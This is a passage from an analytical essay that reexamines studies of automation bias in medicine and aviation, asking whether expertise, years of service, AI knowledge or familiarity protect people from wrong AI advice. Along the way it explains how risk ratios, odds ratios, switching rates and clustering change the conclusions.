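### Having a judgment to compare

Xu told Zewe that the difference arises because a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. A non-expert who does this has no earlier opinion to compare with a fluent but wrong explanation.

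A simple calculation shows why an independent judgment helps only if it is good enough. Suppose that a reader answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, that the aid does so with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the reader is:

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

In the knee study, the AI was right on about 91% of scans. Applied to each group's accuracy without the AI, the formula gives a specialist a 73% chance of being right when disagreeing with the AI, a trainee 47% and a general orthopedist 27%. The specialists therefore had good reason to trust their own readings, while the general orthopedists would have done better to defer to the AI. These figures are rough because scans that are hard for people are often hard for the AI too.

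On this account, a novice can follow wrong advice without being careless. According to Hall, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2. Anyone who believed those ratings would follow the AI in most disagreements. The same reasoning applies to advice from a colleague. Rainey and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Susanne Gaube and others in which physicians followed advice to the same extent whether it came from a person or an AI.

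The calculation also implies that experts could lose their protection as aids improve. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the knee specialists' chance of being right when they disagreed with it would drop from 73% to 22%. They would then do better by following the AI in nearly every disagreement, which would also mean accepting most of its rare errors.

The skin study fits this account less well. The AI was right on about 79% of the physicians' images, but with its help the physicians' first diagnoses were correct only about 33% of the time. Many apparently ranked a weaker diagnosis of their own first, although the right answer was often among the three diagnoses they listed. Their resistance to bad advice was therefore partly a reluctance to take advice in general, which also lowered their accuracy.

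### Seeing the AI's answer first

If comparing the advice with their own judgment protects experts, seeing the advice before forming a judgment should weaken that protection. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to two groups. One group diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. The other saw the image and the AI's answer together, and later reconsidered with the answer hidden.

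Both the public and the physicians were more deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among the public, the share of deferential participants rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who read the language model's explanations. Because the order was randomly assigned, differences in diagnostic skill are a less likely explanation here than in the comparison between students and physicians.

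Columbia DBMI concludes that physicians' ability to catch the AI's errors depends on thinking for themselves first. This is plausible, but the evidence from physicians is limited. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The order also had no detectable effect on the physicians' final overall accuracy, probably because following the AI usually helped.

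The brain scan study gives some reason to doubt that experts always need to judge a case before seeing the software's output. Kim and colleagues told all their readers to look at the software's marks before the original images, and the neuroradiologists still gave the false marks no extra weight. They may have been able to judge one small stretch of artery afresh even after seeing a mark on it, which may be harder to do when choosing a diagnosis from hundreds of possible skin diseases.

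### How often the advice was wrong

Advice was wrong on 50% of the brain scans, 43% of the X-ray examinations, 30% of the mammograms in the main set and about 21% of the physicians' skin images. *Augmentation or erosion?* objects that the mammogram study's error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use.

Studies in which the aid errs often could exaggerate the benefit of expertise. Experts are better placed to notice the repeated mistakes, and can then be more cautious for the rest of the session. They would get no such warning from an aid that errs once a month. In the X-ray study, trust in AI fell further among radiographers than among students, which may reflect this effect. On a scale from 0 to 5, the radiographers' average fell from 3.9 before the test to 3.0 during it, while the students' fell from 4.1 to 3.5.

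The objection is weaker for the knee study, in which the AI was wrong on only 9% of scans and the specialists still did much better than the general orthopedists. But these clinicians had an unusual advantage, because before the test the researchers showed them examples of the AI's correct and incorrect diagnoses and warned them not to rely on it completely.

Frequent false alarms are also realistic in some kinds of screening. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which 2% of people have an aneurysm, and software that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of people without one. About 16% of all scans would trigger a false alarm, and about nine in ten alarms would be false. A radiologist using such software would see it make mistakes every day, much as the readers in the study did.

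### Problems that the aid does not flag

All five studies tested what happens when an aid gives a wrong answer or flags something harmless. None isolated the errors readers make when an aid fails to flag a real problem. Kim and colleagues did not test aneurysms that the software had missed, and many of their readers worried little about such misses because they assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very few.

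An eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that experts may be much more vulnerable to automation bias than this case implies. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study is small and had no novice group, so it can't show whether beginners would have lost more. But the 32-point loss is similar to the 25-point loss that Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 with an older aid.

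Xu's explanation may account for the contrast. A false mark directs an expert to a particular place, which the expert can examine and judge to be normal. When the aid fails to mark a cancer, the expert may never look at it closely enough to disagree with the aid.

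## Why the same data can show a small or a large effect

Part of the dispute over expertise comes from how people calculate the effect. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists made about a third fewer errors than beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Calculated from the same readings, their odds of an error were about 70% lower.

The radiologists' accuracy figures imply error rates of 80.2% for beginners and 54.5% for the very experienced group. We can compare the groups in at least four ways.

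| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in error rates | 80.2 − 54.5 | 25.7 percentage points | How many fewer errors experts make per 100 wrong suggestions |
| Risk ratio | 54.5 / 80.2 | 0.68 | Experts' error rate as a share of beginners' |
| Odds ratio | (54.5/45.5) / (80.2/19.8) | 0.30 | Experts' odds of an error as a share of beginners' |
| Ratio of accuracy drops | (82.3 − 45.5) / (79.7 − 19.8) | 0.61 | How strongly experts' accuracy depended on whether the suggestion was right, relative to beginners' |

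Predicting how many wrong suggestions will lead to errors requires the risk difference or the risk ratio. Out of 1,000 wrong suggestions, beginners would accept or otherwise misjudge about 802 and experts about 545. An analyst who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would expect only about 240 errors from experts.

The ratio of accuracy drops, 36.8 points against 59.9, seems closest to the effect of the AI itself, because it compares each group with its own performance when the suggestions were correct. But the correct suggestions had also improved that performance.

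### Correct advice is not a baseline

The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong advice is the sum of what readers gain from correct advice and what they lose from wrong advice. One reader might gain 30 points from correct advice and lose 30 from wrong advice, while another gains nothing and loses 60. Both show a 60-point drop, although wrong advice harmed the second reader twice as much.

Ordinary skill at reading mammograms could also account for the whole gap of 25.7 points, even if experience gave no protection against the aid's wrong suggestions. Suppose those suggestions led beginners and experts alike to abandon 40% of the readings they would have got right alone. If beginners could read 33% of these mammograms correctly without help and experts 76%, they would score about 19.8% and 45.5% with the aid, as they did in the experiment.

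Now suppose both groups could read 80% of the mammograms correctly without help. To reach the same results, beginners would have to abandon about 75% of their correct readings and experts only 43%, so experience would protect readers a great deal. We can't tell which account is right unless we know how well each group reads without help.

The cases a real AI system gets wrong can be much harder for people than the cases it gets right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. Before seeing the AI's output, the endoscopists were right in 73% of assessments where the AI was also right, but in only 45% where it was wrong. An analyst who used the 73% as the baseline for the cases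 the AI got wrong would find a 27-point drop before the AI had influenced anyone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how often physicians who appear to follow a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same error without it. Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When the software produced a wrong suggestion but kept it hidden, physicians made that wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40.4%). The 16.5-point difference was not statistically significant. The skin study's measure of deference, on which physicians appeared less deferential than students, also fails to separate deference from coincidental agreement.

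### Counting correct answers that people abandon

A better test of resistance takes reversals like those that Wang and colleagues counted in the knee study and divides them by the number of correct answers people had to lose:

switching rate = correct answers changed to wrong ones after bad advice / correct answers given before bad advice

The division allows for the fact that experts usually start with more correct answers.

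Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, collected the data for such a test from 26 British general practitioners, and published the study with colleagues in 2014. For each of 20 written cases, the doctors chose a prescription, saw simulated computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and could then change their prescription.

The doctors changed a correct prescription to a wrong one 27 times. This is 5.2% of all 520 decisions, the rate Goddard emphasizes, or 17.3% of the 156 decisions where the advice was wrong. But the doctors were right only about half the time before they saw the advice. If that was also true in the cases with wrong advice, they started with about 79 correct prescriptions in those cases and changed about 34% of them to wrong ones.

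Goddard's findings on experience can also be described in different ways. In the thesis, Goddard compared 14 doctors who had 2 to 12 years of experience with 12 who had 15 to 40 years. Goddard writes in the discussion chapter that the less experienced group made more harmful switches, but writes in the abstract that lower experience was associated with more switching in general "but not higher AB [automation bias] rate". Both descriptions rest on a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). That *p*-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and the two-sided equivalent would be about 0.14.

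The study was too small to settle the question. If the more experienced doctors truly made harmful switches half as often, we would expect the less experienced doctors to have made about 19 of the 27 switches and the more experienced doctors about 8. Even that split would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold in a simple two-sided test. The result is therefore about as consistent with a halved error rate as with a much smaller benefit.

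Experience was not significantly related to accuracy before the advice, so better prescribing is not an obvious explanation for any difference. However, more experienced doctors changed fewer answers of every kind (a correlation of −0.61). They may have been more settled in their views without being any better at recognizing bad advice.

In the Barrett's study, when the AI was wrong, experts abandoned 5 of 18 initially correct diagnoses (28%) and non-experts abandoned 15 of 52 (29%), a risk ratio of 0.96. But the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 0.4 to 2.3 even if we treat each diagnosis as independent, so experts could be much more or much less resistant than non-experts to wrong AI advice. The non-experts also averaged 10 years in clinical practice, compared with 15 for the experts, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

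By contrast, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found less automation bias among more experienced clinicians diagnosing ear infections. Its index of automation bias, in which values above 1 mean that the AI is misleading clinicians toward the wrong diagnosis, was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for physicians with up to 5 years of experience, 1.1 for those with 6 to 10 years, and 0.9 for those with 11 years or more. The more experienced physicians were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they apparently weren't just ignoring its advice.

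### Limits of the switching rate

As in the knee study, some reversals were not caused by bad advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after using the AI, but in 33 of these cases the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. Only the other 13 could reflect bad advice about the diagnosis, so counting all 46 would overstate the problem by a factor of about 3.5.

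A second reading without AI would show how often people change their minds anyway. Goddard instead tried to limit such changes by not letting doctors reread a case after they saw the advice, although this made the task less like real prescribing.

Experts' and novices' switching rates are also based on different sets of cases. Novices' correct answers come mostly from easy cases, along with some lucky guesses. Experts get the easy cases right too, but also harder ones, where they may hold their judgments less firmly. An expert could therefore have a higher switching rate overall while being more resistant than a novice on every individual case. Lucky guesses could have the opposite effect by raising novices' rate, since novices have little reason to defend them. Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing the groups on the same cases and recording how confident people were before the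 advice.

### Results that mix good and bad advice

Some studies find no effect of experience because they measure overall accuracy, which is much broader than resistance to wrong advice. An expert who takes less advice of every kind loses less accuracy when the aid is wrong but gains less when it is right, and these differences can cancel out in the overall score.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested dermatologists with up to 50 years of experience. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with wrong advice. The overall change in accuracy did not differ significantly between early-career and established dermatologists, but this comparison may have hidden a difference in how much wrong advice reduced each group's accuracy.

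Errors can also cancel out when researchers average them. In a mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, average error did not differ significantly with experience of reading mammograms or using AI. The averages were 0.05 for radiologists with little experience of AI and 0.06 for those with more, with standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.84. Because the averages are so close to zero and the spread is so wide, overdiagnoses almost certainly counted as positive and underdiagnoses as negative. A radiologist who made many errors in both directions could then have the same average as one who made none.

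Measures of reliance can exaggerate the benefit of experience. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI when they estimated the percentage of tumor cells. They measured reliance by dividing the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% scores 0.5, regardless of the true answer. A low score shows independence from the AI, but the person may have ignored good advice.

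In the middle-ear study, when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, otology professors accepted the AI's in 66% of cases, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. The professors' lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that expertise protected them from error, because 15 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's diagnosis ended in a wrong final diagnosis.

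### Thirty readings from three people

Even a good measure can mislead when few people are tested. In Kim and colleagues' brain scan study, the 30 readings that showed no change among neuroradiologists came from only three people, who each judged the same 10 false marks.

Statisticians allow for this clustering by working out how many independent observations the data are worth:

effective number = total readings / [1 + (readings per person − 1) × correlation]

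The correlation measures how much more alike one person's readings are than readings by different people. If it were 0.1, the 30 readings would give about as much information as 16 independent ones, and if it were 0.3, only about as much as 8. Kim and colleagues counted every reading when they planned their study, and judged it large enough because they had 360 readings and needed 208. That calculation assumes that another reading by the same radiologist is as informative as one by a different radiologist.

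The finding of no change among the neuroradiologists is much less certain than it appears, because there were only three of them. Suppose that, with the software, one cleared one more false mark than before, another cleared one fewer, and the third cleared the same number. The average change would be zero, as in the study, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about 25. A fall of 25 points would be larger than the 13-point fall among the board-certified radiologists and more than half the 40-point fall among the residents.

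The difference between residents and neuroradiologists is also hard to establish with so few people. Six readers can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if the software misled every resident more than every neuroradiologist, an exact rank test would give a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with three readers, urges caution about its estimates of how much readers vary. Kim and colleagues' result is still encouraging, but it cannot show that experienced neuroradiologists in general are immune to false marks.

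The mammography result is more robust. Dratsch and colleagues reported standard deviations in accuracy of 14.0 points among the 11 beginners and 9.1 among the five experts. If we treat each radiologist as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the 25.7-point gap between the groups runs from about 13 to 38 points. The experts' lead is therefore probably real, although the interval doesn't show how much of it comes from resistance to the AI.

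### How difficult the cases are

When experts make many errors on hard cases, as the pilots did, novices can't do much worse. When nearly everyone rejects a wrong suggestion, the difference in percentage points must also be small, even if experts make proportionally far fewer errors.

The table uses the odds ratio of 0.30 from the mammography experiment, on the assumption that it stays the same as cases become easier. Only the row with a beginners' error rate of 80.2% comes from real data.

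| Beginners' error rate | Experts' error rate | Gap | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93.5% | 4.5 points | 0.95 |
| 80.2% | 54.5% | 25.7 points | 0.68 |
| 50% | 22.8% | 27.2 points | 0.46 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 6.8 points | 0.32 |

A researcher who tested only the hardest cases would conclude that experience barely matters, while one who tested only the easiest would find that experts make about a third as many errors. We don't know whether the odds ratio stays constant across cases, but the example shows why a risk ratio from one set of cases may not apply to another.

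Goddard wanted prescribing cases hard enough for correct advice to make a measurable difference, since doctors who already get everything right cannot improve. This is sensible for studying an aid's benefits, but it also means doctors start with fewer correct answers for wrong advice to overturn, which makes differences in switching harder to detect.

### What reviews of many studies find

Pooling studies could overcome some of these problems, but two recent reviews that might have pooled estimates of the effect of expertise did not. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six sets of results from more than 300 medical professionals who made a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then made a final decision. It pooled a measure of how often wrong advice overturned correct decisions, but did not break it down by experience.

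Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias as the logarithm of an odds ratio that compares correct decisions abandoned after wrong advice with correct decisions kept. Zero on this scale means that people abandon correct decisions as often as they keep them, so bad advice can still cause many errors when the value is well below zero. The pooled value is −1.50 in their table and −1.83 in their text. They call automation bias "negligible" in these studies because every value was well below zero, but the pooled values correspond to professionals abandoning very roughly 15% to 20% of their correct decisions when the AI was wrong.

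*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each, a requirement that would rule out both the mammography and the brain scan experiments. Eleven of the studies examined whether expertise affected how clinicians acted on AI recommendations. In four, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven found no clear relationship. Most of these results concern agreement with advice in general, but the review also identifies two studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

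The seven studies that found no clear relationship are only weak evidence that expertise makes no difference. If experts do follow AI less, and each study had a 40% chance of detecting this, we would expect four or five of the 11 studies to find it, and four did. If there were no relationship, we would expect fewer than one to find a significant difference in that direction by chance. Selective publication could account for some of the four positive results.

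## Which kinds of experience protect

The "experts" and "novices" that studies compare often differ in task skill, years of service and familiarity with AI at once. Of the three, task skill has the best evidence that it protects against automation-bias errors.

### Skill at the task

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine the same eight chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. For each participant, six of the proposed diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

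| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Followed one of the two | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Share of all wrong advice followed | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Share of all right advice accepted | about 90% | about 75% |

In the study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice 12.6 percentage points less often than the other physicians, a risk ratio of 0.80. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 21 points. The benefit is real but modest, since the radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. The paper gives the number of participants who followed or rejected both wrong diagnoses, and the other figures are calculated from its results.

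The benefit looks larger if we also consider how often physicians accepted right advice. Radiologists accepted right advice about 41 points more often than wrong advice, while the other physicians accepted it only about 13 points more often, so radiologists were much better at telling the two apart. The paper's main comparison doesn't show this difference. Right advice raised accuracy by about 40 points among radiologists and 38 points among the others, which makes the two groups look equally dependent on the advice. But the other physicians were less accurate whether the advice was right or wrong, because they rejected more right advice and accepted more wrong advice.

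Nobody read the X-rays without advice, so we can't calculate excess error, but the experiment suggests that skill protected the radiologists more than suspicion of AI did. They rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often.

Experiments on pilots suggest how skill might help. In one, 14 pilots with more expertise and 14 with less each flew 16 simulated flights, and had to diagnose and deal with a failure in half of them. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and varied how strongly the warning signs pointed to a particular failure and whether several signs went together. The more expert pilots generally made faster and more accurate decisions. When something failed, mainly the more expert pilots paid more attention to the relevant instruments, and greater attention to these was associated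 with more accurate decisions. Both groups decided faster when a sign pointed clearly to one failure, but only the more expert pilots decided faster when several signs went together.

In another experiment, 24 pilots and 26 non-pilots watched video clips of a cockpit and tried to spot faulty instruments. The pilots found more of them, even though they spent less time on each instrument, and they moved between instruments more often.

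Neither experiment measured automation bias, but the results suggest that expertise makes verification easier. A pilot who knows which readings should change together can check a warning in a few glances. The pilot still has to look at those readings, though, and the airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning apparently didn't check them.

### Years of service

Years of experience are a poor measure of skill, at least among people who are already qualified. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value.

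The AI reduced the average error by 0.47 points in the half of the radiologists who benefited most and raised it by 0.36 in the other half. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and experience with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. When Yu and colleagues combined all three factors, the radiologists they predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those they predicted would benefit less improved by 0.09.

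This is good evidence that years of service don't predict the average effect of AI, but it is little evidence about whether they help radiologists resist bad advice. The average covers all of the AI's predictions, most of which were close to the reference value. The AI was off by less than 20 points in more than 176,000 observations and by more than 80 in only 371. In those 371, it raised radiologists' error by about 17 points. Even if the veterans had escaped this harm completely, their average result would have improved by less than 0.04 points, far too little to detect with a margin of error of about 0.3.

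Radiologists' skill without the AI did not reliably predict the AI's effect on them either, but it did predict their accuracy with it. Those in the lowest band of unaided error had an average error of about 8 points with the AI, compared with about 15 for those in the highest band.

Yu and colleagues also show how a study can wrongly conclude that AI helps weaker radiologists most. Weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they measured skill on one set and benefit on another. Someone who does badly on a case partly through bad luck will probably do better the next time, with or without AI, and using the same X-rays for both measures can make that improvement look like a benefit of AI.

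Some studies that avoid this problem by sorting readers by years of experience still find larger gains among juniors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found this in several of the 13 studies that reported results for individual readers, though many had only one reader in an experience group. Larger gains from AI also don't show that juniors are more likely to be misled by it.

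The same limit applies to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026), a survey of 231 emergency doctors in Turkey. The AI's output made doctors at every level of seniority more likely to order a CT scan. But the AI was right about every X-ray, so the doctors who changed their minds were usually correct to do so.

A study could isolate the effect of seniority by comparing people who are equally accurate without the aid but differ in years of experience, using cases where the aid is wrong. Gaube and colleagues came fairly close by analyzing each specialty separately. Radiologists with more years of practice were more accurate overall, but years of practice did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

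That result is weaker than it sounds, because each radiologist saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had the same 49.6% chance of following each one, about 25% would have followed both by chance, and 27.5% actually did. The test could barely distinguish radiologists who were more prone to following wrong diagnoses from those who followed both by chance, so it could easily have missed a real effect of seniority.

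Some of the studies described earlier, including the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, found that people with more years of experience made fewer errors when the advice was wrong. But the beginners in that experiment had barely started reading mammograms, so the extra years almost certainly brought skill at the task being tested. Extra years may add much less once people have finished learning the job. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 Polish endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and found no sign that those who had left medical school earlier detected more precancerous growths. The odds of finding one fell by about 2% with each extra year, a trend that could be due to chance.

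### Knowledge of AI and confidence

Knowing more about AI might help people catch its mistakes, but a little knowledge could also make them overconfident. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers measured each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it (using two quiz questions), and experience with programming and using AI applications.

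The table shows the estimated probability that participants changed their answer after a recommendation from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. On their account, people with almost no background in AI distrust it, those with some background rely on it too much, and those with the most rely on it about as much as they should.

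The evidence for the rise is stronger than for the fall, because few participants had much AI background. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions completely correctly. The combined measure averaged 0.23 and reached 0.86 at most, and about three quarters of participants scored below 0.31. In the statistical model, the probability of switching peaks at a score of about 0.42, so for most people more AI background went with more switching. In the raw data, the peak comes earlier, near the average score.

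Switching is also not the same as automation bias, since some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one. But the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way question. A better test of whether AI knowledge protects people is how often their switches lead to the right answer. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is encouraging, although people who know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways. Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so we can't tell from their results whether a course would help.

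In the same study, confidence also made people less willing to switch answers. Before the main test, participants identified five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. Those who got all five right later switched answers in 18% of cases after advice from the AI, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

Most of the difference in practice scores was probably luck. Participants averaged 2.65 correct out of five, little better than guessing, and their scores varied only slightly more than expected by chance (a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with about 1.12). Many people with perfect scores had probably gained confidence without being much more skilled than the others. That confidence would make them reject good advice as well as bad.

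AI knowledge may make overconfidence worse. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on research by Fernandes and colleagues in which the most AI-literate users were the most overconfident when they worked with AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people with the most AI background are the best calibrated, because the two studies measured different things. Someone can overestimate their own performance without following more wrong advice.

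Doubt can be useful if it prompts people to check. In Gaube and colleagues' study, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, whether or not they were radiologists. They apparently had some sense that something was wrong but often accepted the wrong advice anyway.

### Familiarity with a reliable aid

A long run of correct outputs gives an operator less reason to check an aid, as the earlier calculation showed. Habit could reduce checking further, because skipping a check usually has no visible consequence. An operator who has seen the aid fail may instead learn to check it, so hours of use alone are a poor measure of familiarity.

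There is some evidence that people search less when they have an aid. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI to detect polyps, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected help from AI. These findings fit the argument, but they show the immediate effect of having an aid, not whether people check less as they get used to it.

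The evidence on familiarity itself is thin. In the study by Yu and colleagues, AI helped or harmed radiologists who had used AI tools before about as much, on average, as those who had not. However, this was experience with AI tools in general, and the result, like the finding on years of service, is weakened by averaging over mostly accurate predictions. In the aircraft experiment, people with moderate experience of AI switched more often than those with none, but those with the most experience switched less.

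Experience with an aid that rarely makes errors could plausibly worsen automation bias, but this is unproven without a direct test. Such a test would follow the same operators for months as they used one reliable aid, occasionally inserting errors to see whether they caught fewer over time.

### Skill after routine AI use

Routine use of an aid might also weaken the skill at the task that helps people catch the aid's errors. Budzyń and colleagues examined this at four Polish centers that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared how often endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

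| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The endoscopists had an average of about 28 years of experience, so if the AI caused the fall, that experience did not prevent it.

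But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program at the same time, in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A different mix of patients or a faster pace of work could have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. This would help explain why the detection rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

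Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's drop could itself be due to chance. Much of the overall fall therefore came from a few people who had started unusually high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at the centers with the highest initial rates, and it could also explain the fall among the five women. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer risk, and the average number found per colonoscopy was almost unchanged.

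Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for decades, and they may have searched less carefully. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may instead have shifted their attention to other parts of the job. They also distinguish this slow change from automation bias, which the main comparison could not measure because the AI was off and gave no advice. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating.

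Later evidence has not confirmed a general loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes the findings as inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found neither gains nor losses in skill. That trial is probably *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It took place in Norway, included endoscopists of varying experience, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. In Japan, a hospital put detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. Improvements in detection there lasted for three years even when endoscopists worked without the software, particularly among those already good at finding adenomas. Some endoscopists may have learned from the AI what to look for.

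Of these kinds of experience, only task expertise has reasonably good evidence of protection, and that evidence mostly concerns wrong advice rather than problems an aid fails to flag. There is no good evidence that extra years of service protect people who are already skilled, or that confidence helps unless it reflects real ability. Knowledge of AI may increase reliance at first, and there is little evidence that deeper knowledge reverses this. Long familiarity with a reliable aid is the most likely to increase errors, because people may check less or lose the skill they need to check well, but no one has yet shown that it does.

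## Teaching operators about automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In one of the experiments behind that claim, a lesson about the bias reduced it without preventing it. Students who had the lesson followed about a third fewer wrong directives than students who received only the usual instructions, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Later lessons about automation bias have had mixed results, and some have made people reject good advice as well as bad.

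### Three sets of instructions

The experiment is the second in Skitka's report to NASA. Its 144 students formed 96 crews, half pairs and half students working alone. As in the first experiment, the aid gave six wrong directives and missed six events, and the students knew it could be wrong. The experimenters gave each crew one of three sets of instructions about checking.

| What the students learned | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share followed |
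|---|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check every directive, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids | 2.59 | 43% |

Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, but the prompt had no detectable effect. Skitka concludes that teaching people about the two errors reduced commission errors, while requiring them to verify did not.

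The reported averages and standard deviations don't support such a sharp distinction. The gap between the first and third groups was 1.25 errors. If 32 crews received each set of instructions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4 to 2.1, so this benefit is probably real. But chance could explain the gaps between the first two groups (0.53) and the last two (0.72). Requiring students to check may therefore have helped somewhat, and we can't tell how much learning about the errors added.

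The evidence is also weaker than it looks in the report. The report gives an F statistic (which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them) of 12.80, but the standard deviations imply only about 3.8. The result would still be statistically significant at the usual threshold, but only narrowly.

### Why omission errors may be harder to reduce

The instructions made no detectable difference to how many unannounced events the students missed. Skitka's full report and the published article, *Automation bias and errors* by Skitka and colleagues (2000), both say that omission errors did not fall. A 1998 conference abstract says they did, but the full report is more reliable because it describes the analysis.

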